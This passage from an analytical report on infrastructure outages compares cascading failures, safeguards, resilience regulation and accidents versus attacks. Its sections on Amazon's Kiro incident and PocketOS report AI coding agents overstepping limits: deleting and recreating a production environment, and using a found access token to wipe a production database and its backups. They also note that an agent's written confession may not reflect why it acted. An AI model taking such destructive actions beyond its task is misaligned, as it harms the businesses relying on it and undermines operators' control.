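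Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer was using a role (a set of account permissions) that allowed more than it should have. Amazon argued that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The Decoder quotes the company as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

The two accounts agree on more than this exchange suggests:

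| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| **Service** | A tool for exploring AWS costs | Cost Explorer |
| **Place** | Parts of mainland China | One of two regions in mainland China |
| **AI tool in use** | Kiro | Confirms that AI tools were involved |
| **Duration** | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| **Agent's action** | Deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirms nor denies this |
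| **Explanation** | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | The engineer's role had overly broad permissions |

They also disagree about an earlier incident that employees said involved another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. In its post, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a milder statement, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the incident disrupted only an internal system.

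### Agent error or permission error?

The explanations for the Kiro incident do not exclude each other. An operator, whether a person or an agent, can delete an environment only if the role permits it and the operator then chooses to do it:

P(deletion) = P(role permits deletion) × P(operator chooses deletion, given permission)

Amazon's explanation concerns the first factor, and the employees' account mostly concerns the second. Suppose that Amazon carries out 10,000 repairs and that in 100 of them the role wrongly permits deletion. If engineers would make a mistaken deletion in one of every 1,000 such repairs and an agent in one of every 20, Amazon should expect 0.1 mistaken deletions with engineers and five with the agent. Amazon could truthfully say that a person might have made the agent's mistake, even though the agent was 50 times as likely to make it. Correcting the roles would prevent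 all of these deletions, whether engineers or an agent did the repairs.

A log showing what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed and whether anyone approved the commands could settle much of the dispute. If the engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment, the agent was following instructions. If the engineer asked for a small correction and Kiro deleted everything, the agent made a poor choice that its permissions allowed. Amazon could also have Kiro repeat the task many times in a copy of the environment, give the same task to a group of engineers, and compare how often Kiro and the engineers chose deletion.

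Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require mistake rates for comparable tasks, not just a count of outages, and Amazon's reply did not include them. The public evidence establishes that there was a permission error. It is plausible that the agent also made an error, but this is unproven.

One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers. Review could stop a bad command from a person or an agent if the reviewer understands what the command will do. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. Amazon also added training on its AI tools while encouraging their use. It reportedly aimed to have 80 per cent of its developers using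 AI for coding every week.

### Amazon's store in March 2026

The dispute resumed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail website within a week. Tom's Hardware reported that the longest outage kept customers from seeing product details or completing purchases for six hours, and that Amazon blamed a faulty code deployment. This disruption was much larger than the one in December, but the evidence that AI contributed to it is weaker.

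That evidence comes from a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times both saw this wording, and that somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The original note is good evidence that, before the matter became public, at least one person at Amazon believed AI-assisted changes were a factor. The deletion is harder to interpret, since a manager might remove a claim because it is wrong or because it is embarrassing.

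Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that none involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one user's mistake spread too far.

That description is too narrow, because the missing limit explains how far the damage spread, but the wrong advice helped to start it. An engineer might have read the same outdated page without an AI tool, but could then have seen its date or noticed that it described an older system. A tool's summary can hide those clues. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

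Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a new approval rule in its headline, but Amazon called reports of such a requirement false. In November, Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported that the company's revised guidelines for engineers emphasised results for customers over how much AI they used. This was a change in emphasis from the earlier weekly target, but it may not have been a response to the outages.

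### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Crane, it did so with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

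The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent encountered a mismatch in credentials, the codes that programs use to identify themselves, and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The agent reportedly used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this.

Some of these details come from the agent. Crane asked it to explain what it had done, and it produced what he calls a written confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about such statements. A language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match the actual cause of its earlier action, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. Railway's record of the command would be better evidence of what happened, though it could not show why the agent issued the command.

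As at Amazon, the agent had more access than its task required, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that PocketOS was using it on live systems rather than in a test environment. The deletion also took only nine seconds, which left nobody time to intervene. The recent backups were on the same volume as the data, so one command removed both. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but recovery would have been much less uncertain with a copy stored elsewhere that the token could not delete.

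## What the failures share, and which safeguards held

Most of the failures described so far began when an ordinary event, such as a busy hour or a routine change, met a latent defect. This table compares eleven of them:

| Failure | Trigger | Latent defect or weakness | How it spread | What stopped it | Why recovery was slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ohio, 2003** | Lines touched trees | Race condition in alarm software; relays that reacted to overload | Power moved to other lines, which tripped | Early trips shielded areas to the south and west | Over 500 generating units had shut down |
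| **Flash crash, 2010** | Large automated sale in a thin market | Selling rule that ignored price | Resale raised volume; arbitrage carried the fall to shares | Five-second halt, then returning buyers | Prices recovered in minutes |
| **Knight, 2012** | Orders for a new service | Old code with no working counter | Staff reactivated the old code on seven more servers | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes | Staff misjudged the cause |
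| **NATS, 2023** | One flight plan | No rule for duplicate waypoint codes | The backup ran the same software | Engineers isolated the message | The queue kept resending it |
| **CrowdStrike, 2024** | Pattern that used a 21st field | Sensor supplied 20 values | One release reached every customer | Withdrawal after 78 minutes | Machines needed repair one by one |
| **Iberia, 2025** | Rising voltage | Little margin before generators disconnected | Each disconnection raised the voltage | Links to neighbouring grids tripped | Several restart attempts failed |
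| **Amazon, 2025** | Unusually slow program | Race condition in address records | Dependent services failed, then retried | Engineers limited work and cleared queues | No procedure existed |
| **Cloudflare, November 2025** | Change to database permissions | Program halted if a file was too long | The file went to every server | Staff sent out a good file | The fault came and went like an attack |
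| **Waymo, 2025** | Power cut | One pool of remote staff | Hundreds of cars asked for help together | Waymo suspended rides | The emergency line was overloaded too |
| **Microsoft, 2026** | Peak traffic with servers missing | Lock contention | Redirected users overloaded other servers | Engineers reversed an old change | Waiting traffic swamped returning servers |
| **US air traffic, 2026** | Router installed on a faulty line | Broadcasting enabled at the network's edge, according to Cisco | Connection attempts flooded the network | L3Harris cut off two sites | Staff took hours to trace the source |

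Several of these failures spread through measures meant to keep a service running. NATS's backup took over and stopped on the same flight plan, Amazon's lease managers kept retrying, and Microsoft's traffic system sent users to servers that then failed too. Such measures work well when a few parts fail for separate reasons, but they did harm where every part had the same weakness or the remaining parts had no spare capacity.

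### How well the theories fit

Perrow's normal accident requires several failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw, and the Iberian blackout fits this part of his definition best. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an analysis of the expert panel's final report, notes that none of the contributing factors would have caused the collapse alone. According to the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. These results are better evidence of interaction than a list of contributing factors, because they estimate the effect of changing one factor.

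Perrow's later wording also requires that everybody tried very hard to be safe, and it is doubtful that everybody in Spain did. Some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to tolerate, and some did so without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass.

The 2003 blackout and the Amazon and Microsoft outages also required a combination of faults or unusual conditions. CrowdStrike's outage was much simpler, because one file set off the same defect on millions of machines. Cloudflare's November outage and the failure of NATS's backup were similar. If inadequate or missing safeguards, such as CrowdStrike's validator and its lack of a staged rollout, also counted as failures, almost any accident would have several and Perrow's condition would exclude very little.

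Leveson stresses accidents in which every part meets its specification. The data centres that left Virginia's grid in 2024 fit this description, as do Waymo's cars, which waited for an answer as their designers intended. But seven of the eleven failures in the table involved an outright fault in code, so ordinary software reliability matters more than her examples suggest. Her idea that controllers act on a wrong model of the system applies more widely. FirstEnergy's operators thought their grid was healthy, and Amazon's slow program relied on a check that was already out of date.

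High-reliability theory predicts that practised people will contain trouble, and some did. In November 2026, US controllers guided down nearly 3,500 aircraft using the radio and radar that still worked. In July 2026, grid operators at PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes. Both groups had some slack and were doing a version of their normal work. Amazon's engineers were also skilled, but they had no procedure for the collapse they faced, and in Spain most of the cascade took less than 90 seconds.

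### What published inquiries leave out

All of this evidence comes from failures serious enough for somebody to investigate. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only after an event with broad and significant effects on customers. This selection makes safeguards look worse than they are. If a staged rollout catches 99 of every 100 faulty updates, inquiries will cover only the one it misses, and a reader who knows only those inquiries might conclude that staged rollouts never work. NERC's review of the Virginia incident is a valuable exception because it examined an event in which the grid stayed up.

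Public attention has a similar bias. "No one notices when things go right," the engineer Liz Fong-Jones says in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). In the week to 16 November 2026, Americans sent nearly 6 million problem reports to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, the highest weekly total in a year. But the article reports that the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

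Inquiries can also miss important causes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticizes Amazon's summary of the October 2025 outage for not explaining why the repair took so long. The Register blamed the departure of experienced staff. This is plausible but hard to check from outside the company. In Spain, the investigators lacked the data to establish why most of the generators disconnected, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

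### Staged rollout

A staged rollout protects machines that have not yet received a faulty change, but only if the fault appears in time. During a gradual release in December 2025, Cloudflare staff noticed a problem with an internal tool, but then caused an outage by turning the tool off everywhere at once.

Microsoft's staged rollout in July 2026 missed the lock contention. The kind of trigger explains much of the difference. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on any one machine in a day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* machines reveals it within a day is:

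P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of revealing the fault is about 63 per cent with 1,000 machines and over 99 per cent with 5,000. But a fault may appear only when the whole network is short of capacity at a busy hour. If that happens on one day in 1,000, a one-day stage has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, however many machines receive the change. Engineers have to create the shortage on purpose to test for it.

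Software changes that do harm only when a later fault occurs may be common. The research review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes a study by He and colleagues of 256 incidents in four systems built from many small services. Of the faulty software changes, 37.87 per cent had made the system less able to tolerate some later fault. Normal monitoring after a release misses such changes because the later fault may be weeks away. The researchers therefore caused faults deliberately in a test environment and trained a program to recognise when a change had weakened the system. The program's F1-score, which falls if it misses harmful changes or raises false alarms, was 0.9 out of 1.

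### Separate partitions

Partitions divide a system so that a failure in one part cannot pass load or bad data to another. During the Iberian blackout, the links to France and Morocco disconnected within seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, records that the blackout briefly affected a small area of southern France but did not disturb the rest of Europe's grid.

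The separation also cut Spain and Portugal off from outside support. Attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Supplies from France and Morocco helped restart the Spanish grid. A partition therefore works best if staff can safely reconnect the parts.

At Microsoft, barriers between groups of servers did not stop the cascade. Amazon's regions were separate in most respects, but Redshift depended on a single login service in Virginia. An engineer checking a partition needs to trace shared services like this one as well as the main flow of traffic.

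### Spare capacity

Extra capacity absorbs a loss or a surge, and the grid around Virginia had enough to survive when its data centres suddenly disconnected. But planners often size reserves on the assumption that failures are independent. Microsoft cooled two halls of an Australian data centre with five chillers and kept two in reserve, enough to cover the loss of any two. In 2023 a voltage dip stopped all five at once, and only one of the spares worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*.

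A reserve must also act quickly enough. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and so lower voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, a minute before the blackout. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it.

### Load shedding

Load shedding restored the cooling system in Australia. Staff could not restart the stopped chillers because the water in the cooling circuit had become too warm, so they shut down servers until the water cooled enough for the chillers to run. The shutdown interrupted service for large customers, including Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, but the overheating had already damaged some equipment.

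Choosing which work to shed can reduce that harm. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, engineers working on Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on request, held back jobs that could wait. AWS says this gave priority to requests that needed an immediate answer.

In Spain and Portugal, automatic load shedding started as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responded to falling frequency, as it would after an ordinary loss of generators, but had no way to lower excessive voltage. The panel recommended updating these emergency plans to handle rapid voltage changes. In Ohio, shedding load was the right remedy but came too late.

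### Automatic pauses

A pause gives people or programs time to recover, but its effect depends on what else stops. The Chicago exchange's halt in 2010 stopped both buying and selling, but when trading firms paused their own trading, other investors' sell orders stayed active.

NATS's program correctly stopped processing one suspect flight plan, but it also stopped processing all the others. A pause should halt every operation that would make the danger worse and as few others as possible.

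### Different backup software

A separately written backup is less likely to share the main program's defects. Microsoft's second gateway, which had a different design, kept Teams chats and meetings working for most of the outage, as Rediff reports, but it did not help email users.

Running different code gives little protection against bad data, as Cloudflare found in November 2025 when both versions of its proxy read the same faulty file. Before paying for a second program, a company could get some of the same protection for less money by letting the backup keep an older configuration file.

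### Manual operation

People can deal with situations that programmers did not foresee, but they are slow, so manual work is a useful backup only if it can keep up with demand or if somebody can reduce demand. NATS staff could enter by hand only about 7.5 per cent of the flight plans that the program handled in a busy hour, so flights had to wait. IBTimes Australia reports that some staff in Britain's health service used paper records during the Microsoft outage. This kept part of the service going, although some operations were cancelled.

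Connecting reactors by hand was too slow in Spain, where generators producing more than 2.5 gigawatts disconnected in about 78 seconds, so the expert panel recommended automatic voltage control. At the Australian data centre, three people were on site when the chillers failed. Microsoft raised the number to seven, but extra staff alone could not have solved the problem because some chillers would not restart.

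Recovery often depends on manual work that staff rarely practise. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator criticised the grid operator Red Eléctrica over coordination and called for closer control of the power stations that restart the grid. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process. A complete test would require deliberately blacking out part of the country, but operators can test individual power stations and the telephones they would use during a recovery. Failed voice links were among the problems that slowed the 2025 recovery.

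### When redundancy adds interactions

Each backup can interact with the parts it protects. If any of *n* servers can take over work from any other, the number of pairs that can affect each other is:

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten servers form 45 pairs. Connecting ten more raises the total to 190, so doubling the number of servers more than quadruples the possible pairwise interactions.

When Amazon's storage service failed in April 2011, its recovery system did much of the damage, and most of the hardware survived. The service kept copies of customers' data on different machines, and if one copy disappeared, the software made another. InformationWeek's *15 Years of Cloud Outages* explains that this worked when a single disk or server failed. That April, the software wrongly concluded that a huge number had failed and tried to replace the missing copies all at once, which froze the service. Lecture slides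 from the University of Illinois describe the copying as futile and report that 0.07 per cent of the storage volumes were permanently lost.

Engineers who favour redundancy reply that isolation can remove most of these interactions. If the twenty servers work in four sealed groups of five, each group has 10 pairs and the whole system has 40. That is fewer pairs than the original ten servers had, even with twice as many machines. This is a good answer to the claim that redundancy must make a system harder to understand, and it agrees with Perrow's advice to build in modules. The drawback is that a busy group cannot use a quiet group's spare capacity.

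Isolation does not help if the groups share a cause of failure. In September 2025, cuts to two fibre cables disrupted both the main and backup data routes for air traffic control around Dallas. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that flights stopped for about five hours. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed the cable company's service and said L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked. A test that disconnected the main route could have revealed the problem with the backup before the cables failed.

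### Studies of cloud incidents

Larger collections of incidents help to show whether these cases are typical. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) examines why internet services with so much redundancy still fail, using 1,247 news reports and published reviews of 597 unplanned outages at 32 services from 2009 to 2015. The number of outages suggests that backups did not always keep services running, but it does not show how many failures they prevented.

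*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors caused most of the outages for which Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud reported a cause. Heavy load, failed machines, network errors and maintenance were also important causes of outages confined to one region. But 122 reports, or 45.69 per cent, gave no cause, and Amazon named one so rarely that the researchers left the company out.

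The true share of events that involved configuration is very uncertain because many causes are missing. The percentages imply 267 events, of which about 136 had enough information to classify. A bare majority of those would be 69. The share among all 267 would then be between 26 per cent, if none of the unclassified events involved configuration, and 75 per cent, if all of them did.

*Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) quotes a much lower figure from Facebook, where configuration errors contributed to 16 per cent of incidents. Facebook's count may include many small problems that outsiders never saw. Configuration errors could also be more common among large outages because companies often send settings to all their machines at once, as Cloudflare did.

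Race conditions like those in Ohio and at Amazon also recur. Mytton, summarising research on the software bugs behind Azure incidents, reports that 13 per cent were timing errors and 7 per cent were wrongly set constants. Many of the timing errors involved conflicting access to stored data, the same kind of problem that left DynamoDB without an address.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 incident reports from five cloud systems, and its failure types include configuration errors and cascading failures. One outage can be both, because the first describes how an incident starts and the second how it spreads. The software company Atlassian supplied 429 of the reports, so the overall share of each failure type would partly reflect how Atlassian runs and describes its systems.

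*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) covers 1,302 tasks and 2,203 code reviews from 2015 to 2025 at Wikimedia, the project behind Wikipedia. Staff completed most of the changes they proposed after incidents, which were often changes to configuration. These changes took more effort than others, partly because they required investigation. Staff gave them high priority but, on average, finished them no faster than other work. The review that reports He's findings also describes a financial company with about 1,000 small services. After the company repaired old shortcuts in its design, incidents fell by 84 per cent and the most serious ones by about 90 per cent. Other improvements may have contributed, but the fall is large enough to suggest that routine repair is worthwhile.

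### Resilience rules in 2026

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to test and approve changes to their computer systems, maintain and test recovery plans, report major incidents and plan how they could leave an important technology supplier. European supervisors can also oversee designated suppliers that the sector depends on. Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* reports that 19 have been designated so far.

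NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, covers many more sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing. As adopted, it requires organisations to protect their computer systems against accidents as well as attacks, with backups, recovery plans and checks on suppliers. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours and normally deliver a final report a month later. Each member state applies the directive through its own law.

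Britain's critical third parties regime for suppliers to the financial system began on 1 January 2025, but HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026. They cover companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) explains that the Bank of England and two other regulators can require these companies to test how they would cope with specified failures, assess themselves, accept outside reviews, and report incidents to regulators and affected firms.

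These rules reach some of the observed weaknesses better than others:

| Weakness | What the rules do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A careless change inside a firm, as at Knight | DORA requires firms to test changes and verify them | It does not set how long each stage of a rollout must last |
| No recovery procedure, as at Amazon | All three regimes require preparation for disruption | A test covers only the situations its designers chose |
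| Many firms with one supplier, as with CrowdStrike | DORA and the UK regime supervise designated suppliers | The UK's first list did not include CrowdStrike or Cloudflare |
| Generators or data centres that disconnect together | Little, because the rules concern computer systems | Grid regulators have to set limits for equipment |

Supervision may make a large supplier more careful, but it does not reduce the number of firms that fail when that supplier does. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) cites the October 2025 cloud outage, which affected many British financial firms, as a sign of how dependent they were. The UK government can designate more suppliers later. Even if the list were complete, each bank would still have to decide which services it must keep running without its usual supplier.

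Compulsory incident reports could give regulators a much broader sample than published inquiries do. Regulators would still learn less about safeguards that worked, because a fault that a staged rollout catches early rarely becomes a reportable incident. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. If regulators collected enough of these reports and published them without company names, researchers could start to estimate how often each safeguard succeeds.

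## Accidents compared with deliberate attacks

Telephone and internet companies in the European Union reported serious incidents to regulators long before the NIS2 Directive. Their reports cover more than a decade and separate accidents from misuse. The evidence from other sectors is patchier, and there is almost none on the worst possible events.

### How often each happens

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collects the reports every year. It measures harm in user hours, the number of people who lost a service multiplied by the hours they went without it. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, sort the 188 incidents of 2024 by cause:

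| Cause | Incidents, 2024 | User hours lost, 2024 | Average per incident, 2024 | User hours lost, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 million | 4.8 million | 3,439 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 402 million | 11.5 million | 181 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 million | 24.2 million | 72 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 million | 12.3 million | 214 million |

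Malicious actions made up 8 per cent of incidents in 2024 and caused 11 per cent of the lost hours. The average malicious action led to more lost hours than the average system failure that year, but far fewer in 2023, when 96 system failures caused an average of almost 36 million lost hours each. A few very large outages determine these averages, so a single year is a poor guide to which kind of incident is worse.

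Routine software maintenance did more damage than attacks in both 2023 and 2024. Faulty changes and updates led to over 500 million lost user hours in 2024, nearly three times the total for malicious actions, and 2.7 billion in 2023.

Hacking accounted for almost none of the hours lost in 2024. All the hours lost to malicious acts came from arson (93 million), cut cables (61 million) and stolen cables (30 million). From 2012 to 2024, 114 of 1,930 reported incidents were malicious. About half of those 114 were denial-of-service attacks, and 2 per cent, or about two incidents, involved someone exploiting a software vulnerability.

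These figures cover only incidents large enough for companies to report, and most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which makes trends hard to interpret. Of the 188 incidents, 178 were interruptions of service. An intruder who listens to calls without interrupting them may never appear in the figures, so they are a better measure of disruption than of attacks in general.

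ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* (2025) refers to 4,875 incidents across the EU in the year to June 2025. Denial-of-service attacks made up 77 per cent of them, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* (2025). The total covers many sectors and includes no accidents, so it cannot show whether accidents or attacks are more common.

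The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys the people who run them. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power failures caused 45 per cent of operators' most recent damaging outages. When asked to name up to three common causes of their major outages, 9 per cent of operators with network outages named cyberattacks, and 15 per cent of those with software outages named cyberattacks or other security problems.

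Attacks are more prominent among the worst cases. Three of the ten severe outages of 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list were ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. But the list comes from news coverage and company statements, which Uptime rates as poor in accuracy. Uptime also leaves out most security breaches, except those that could stop a service completely. This lowers the number of attacks in its records and makes the remaining ones look unusually severe.

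A survey for Splunk, which sells security and monitoring software, produced a much higher estimate. It found that about 30 per cent of downtime events were "cybersecurity-driven", according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) describes the project as a study of downtime triggered by cybersecurity incidents, so the subject may have influenced the answers of the 2,000 executives surveyed.

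The label "security-related" is also ambiguous. Donnellan and colleagues note that security-related outages increasingly include wrong settings and disruption during patching (installing corrections to software). By that definition, CrowdStrike's faulty file could count as a security incident, although it was not an attack. Even if attacks caused 30 per cent of outages, most outages would have other causes.

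### What the loss estimates count

The attack that people most often compare with these accidents is NotPetya, which began on 27 June 2017. Hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and they used its updates to distribute malicious software that made computers' disks unreadable. The software displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data. It then spread by itself between machines and disabled companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment had put the damage at more than $10 billion.

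Published estimates for other events are of a similar size or smaller:

| Event | Kind | Estimated loss | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | Over $10 billion | Total damage worldwide |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | $5.4 billion | Losses of the affected Fortune 500 companies |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | About $15 billion | Financial losses worldwide |
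| Jaguar, 2025 | Attack | £1.9 billion | Losses from a five-week shutdown |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Accident | About $7 billion | Costs to employers and users worldwide |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Accident | Just over $1.9 billion | Travellers' lost time and expenses |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Accident | Over $1 billion | Airlines' losses |

Both CrowdStrike figures come from Parametrix, a cloud monitoring and insurance company, as reported in TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*. Parametrix estimated that the outage affected about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. A few days after the outage, Patrick Anderson of the Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, said only that the cost would far exceed $1 billion. *Microsoft IT outage could cost over $1 billion* (Nam, 2024) reports that he based this on the hacking of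 a company that supplies software to car dealers. His figure was a lower limit, so it does not contradict Parametrix's, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the early estimates were.

Anderson's firm also produced the Microsoft estimate. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that estimate and says the outage affected roughly 420 million people. The estimated loss works out to about $17 a person for an outage of nearly 24 hours. Most of it is lost working time, according to 610 KONA's *How Much Did Outlook Crash Cost Microsoft?*, a local radio station's article that cites CNN. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of that work people caught up on later, and would be about half as large if they made up half of it.

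The ground stop estimate is easier to check. Mathews (2026), in *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*, explains that Anderson's firm counted delays and cancellations over four days and subtracted the number that would normally occur. Cancellations cost passengers almost $1.6 billion and delays $378 million. The firm valued an abandoned trip at its price, although most travellers presumably valued it more. The total excludes airlines' own losses, which the investment firm Raymond James put at more than $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Airlines Expected To Lose $1B From FAA Nationwide Grounding*, but its estimate for American Airlines alone ranged from $136 million to $354 million.

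Loss estimates can differ more because of the methods used than because of the events themselves. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, put losses from Amazon's October 2025 outage at up to $581 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *After AWS, Microsoft Faces Wide Azure Outage Before Earnings*. Anderson's figure for Microsoft is twelve times as large. Microsoft's outage may well have been worse, but a company that models losses for insurers has little reason to count office workers' lost time.

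Inflation complicates comparisons over time. Anderson's firm puts direct losses from the 2003 blackout at nearly $10.7 billion in current prices, while the NotPetya figure is not adjusted for inflation and has no published method. None of the totals includes a reliable value for cancelled operations or late cancer referrals. Cuthbertson writes in *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’* that such outages also cost organisations that do not use the failed service, and that nobody can measure the full cost accurately.

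These estimates suggest that the costliest accidents and the costliest attack each did around $10 billion in damage, but they are too uncertain to show which was worst.

Accidents and attacks distribute losses differently. A failure at a shared supplier tends to cost many people a little and usually ends within a day or so. A ransomware attack can cripple one company for much longer. Donnellan and colleagues record that Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, could not sell online for 46 days in 2025 and lost an estimated £300 million. NotPetya was so costly because it spread widely and did lasting damage.

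### The case for putting attacks first

Averages matter less if the main concern is the worst possible event. Accidents happen at arbitrary times, but an attacker can wait until a failure would do more harm. Suppose a power grid is dangerously short of spare capacity for 50 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A random fault has a 0.6 per cent chance of falling in those hours. An attacker who can monitor the grid can always strike during them, so an attack is about 175 times as likely as a random fault to coincide with the shortage.

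Attackers can also disable the means of recovery. Maersk kept copies of the records that controlled access to its network on servers around the world, and NotPetya destroyed nearly all of them at once. Wired reported that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. The copies would have protected Maersk if a few servers had failed independently, but did little against software that looked for every machine it could reach.

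Unlike a repaired defect, an attacker can cause damage again. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that the strikes cut power and damaged structures, that firefighting caused water damage, and that drones disrupted Amazon's sites in the region again weeks later.

Some safeguards against accidents are easy to defeat on purpose. An attacker who controls an update can get it through a staged rollout by keeping it harmless until every machine has it. Microsoft's July 2026 defect stayed hidden in the same way, but by chance.

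The historical record is weak evidence that catastrophic attacks are unlikely. Even 13 years without one would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 21 per cent.

### The case for putting accidents first

The groups most capable of deliberately disabling a continent's power or communications are probably governments, and they have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation and their own reliance on the same networks. Threats and treaties cannot prevent an accident caused by a latent defect, because nobody intends it.

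Attackers must first gain access to a system, while a supplier's updates already have it. The hackers behind NotPetya had to take over M.E.Doc's update system before they could reach its customers. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes through a channel the company's customers had chosen to trust.

A short record cannot rule out an accident much worse than any it contains, and the same is true of attacks. The ordinary events that might develop into such an accident are far more common than attacks.

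Most measures that contain accidents also limit attacks. Partitions, spare capacity, offline backups and practised manual procedures work regardless of what stopped the system. Measures aimed only at intruders do less against accidents and sometimes cause or prolong them. CrowdStrike's product, which is meant to stop attackers, caused an outage itself, and Cloudflare's access controls slowed its engineers' repairs in November 2025.

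This is a good argument for spending first on containment and recovery. Operators should then have someone try to defeat those measures, because a backup that works after a disk failure may be useless if an ordinary administrator's account can delete it. Such testing also helps against accidents, since PocketOS lost its recent backups to one mistaken command.

### Causes that neither label captures

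In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) object to sorting risks into accidents and misuse. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's decision, and leave out the incentives and competitive pressures that made that step likely, which are structural causes.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The immediate explanation was that the car's emergency braking was switched off. But engineers reportedly feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better braking software would not have removed that pressure.

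Several failures in earlier sections have structural causes of this kind. The 610 KONA article puts Microsoft's own loss from the November outage at $200 million to $400 million, without naming a source. If that is roughly right, Microsoft lost only 3 to 6 per cent as much as its customers did. Samuel Mather-Holgate, a financial adviser whom Cuthbertson quotes, expected most businesses to recover little more than credits towards their Microsoft bills. A supplier in that position has too little financial reason to prevent outages, however skilled its engineers are.

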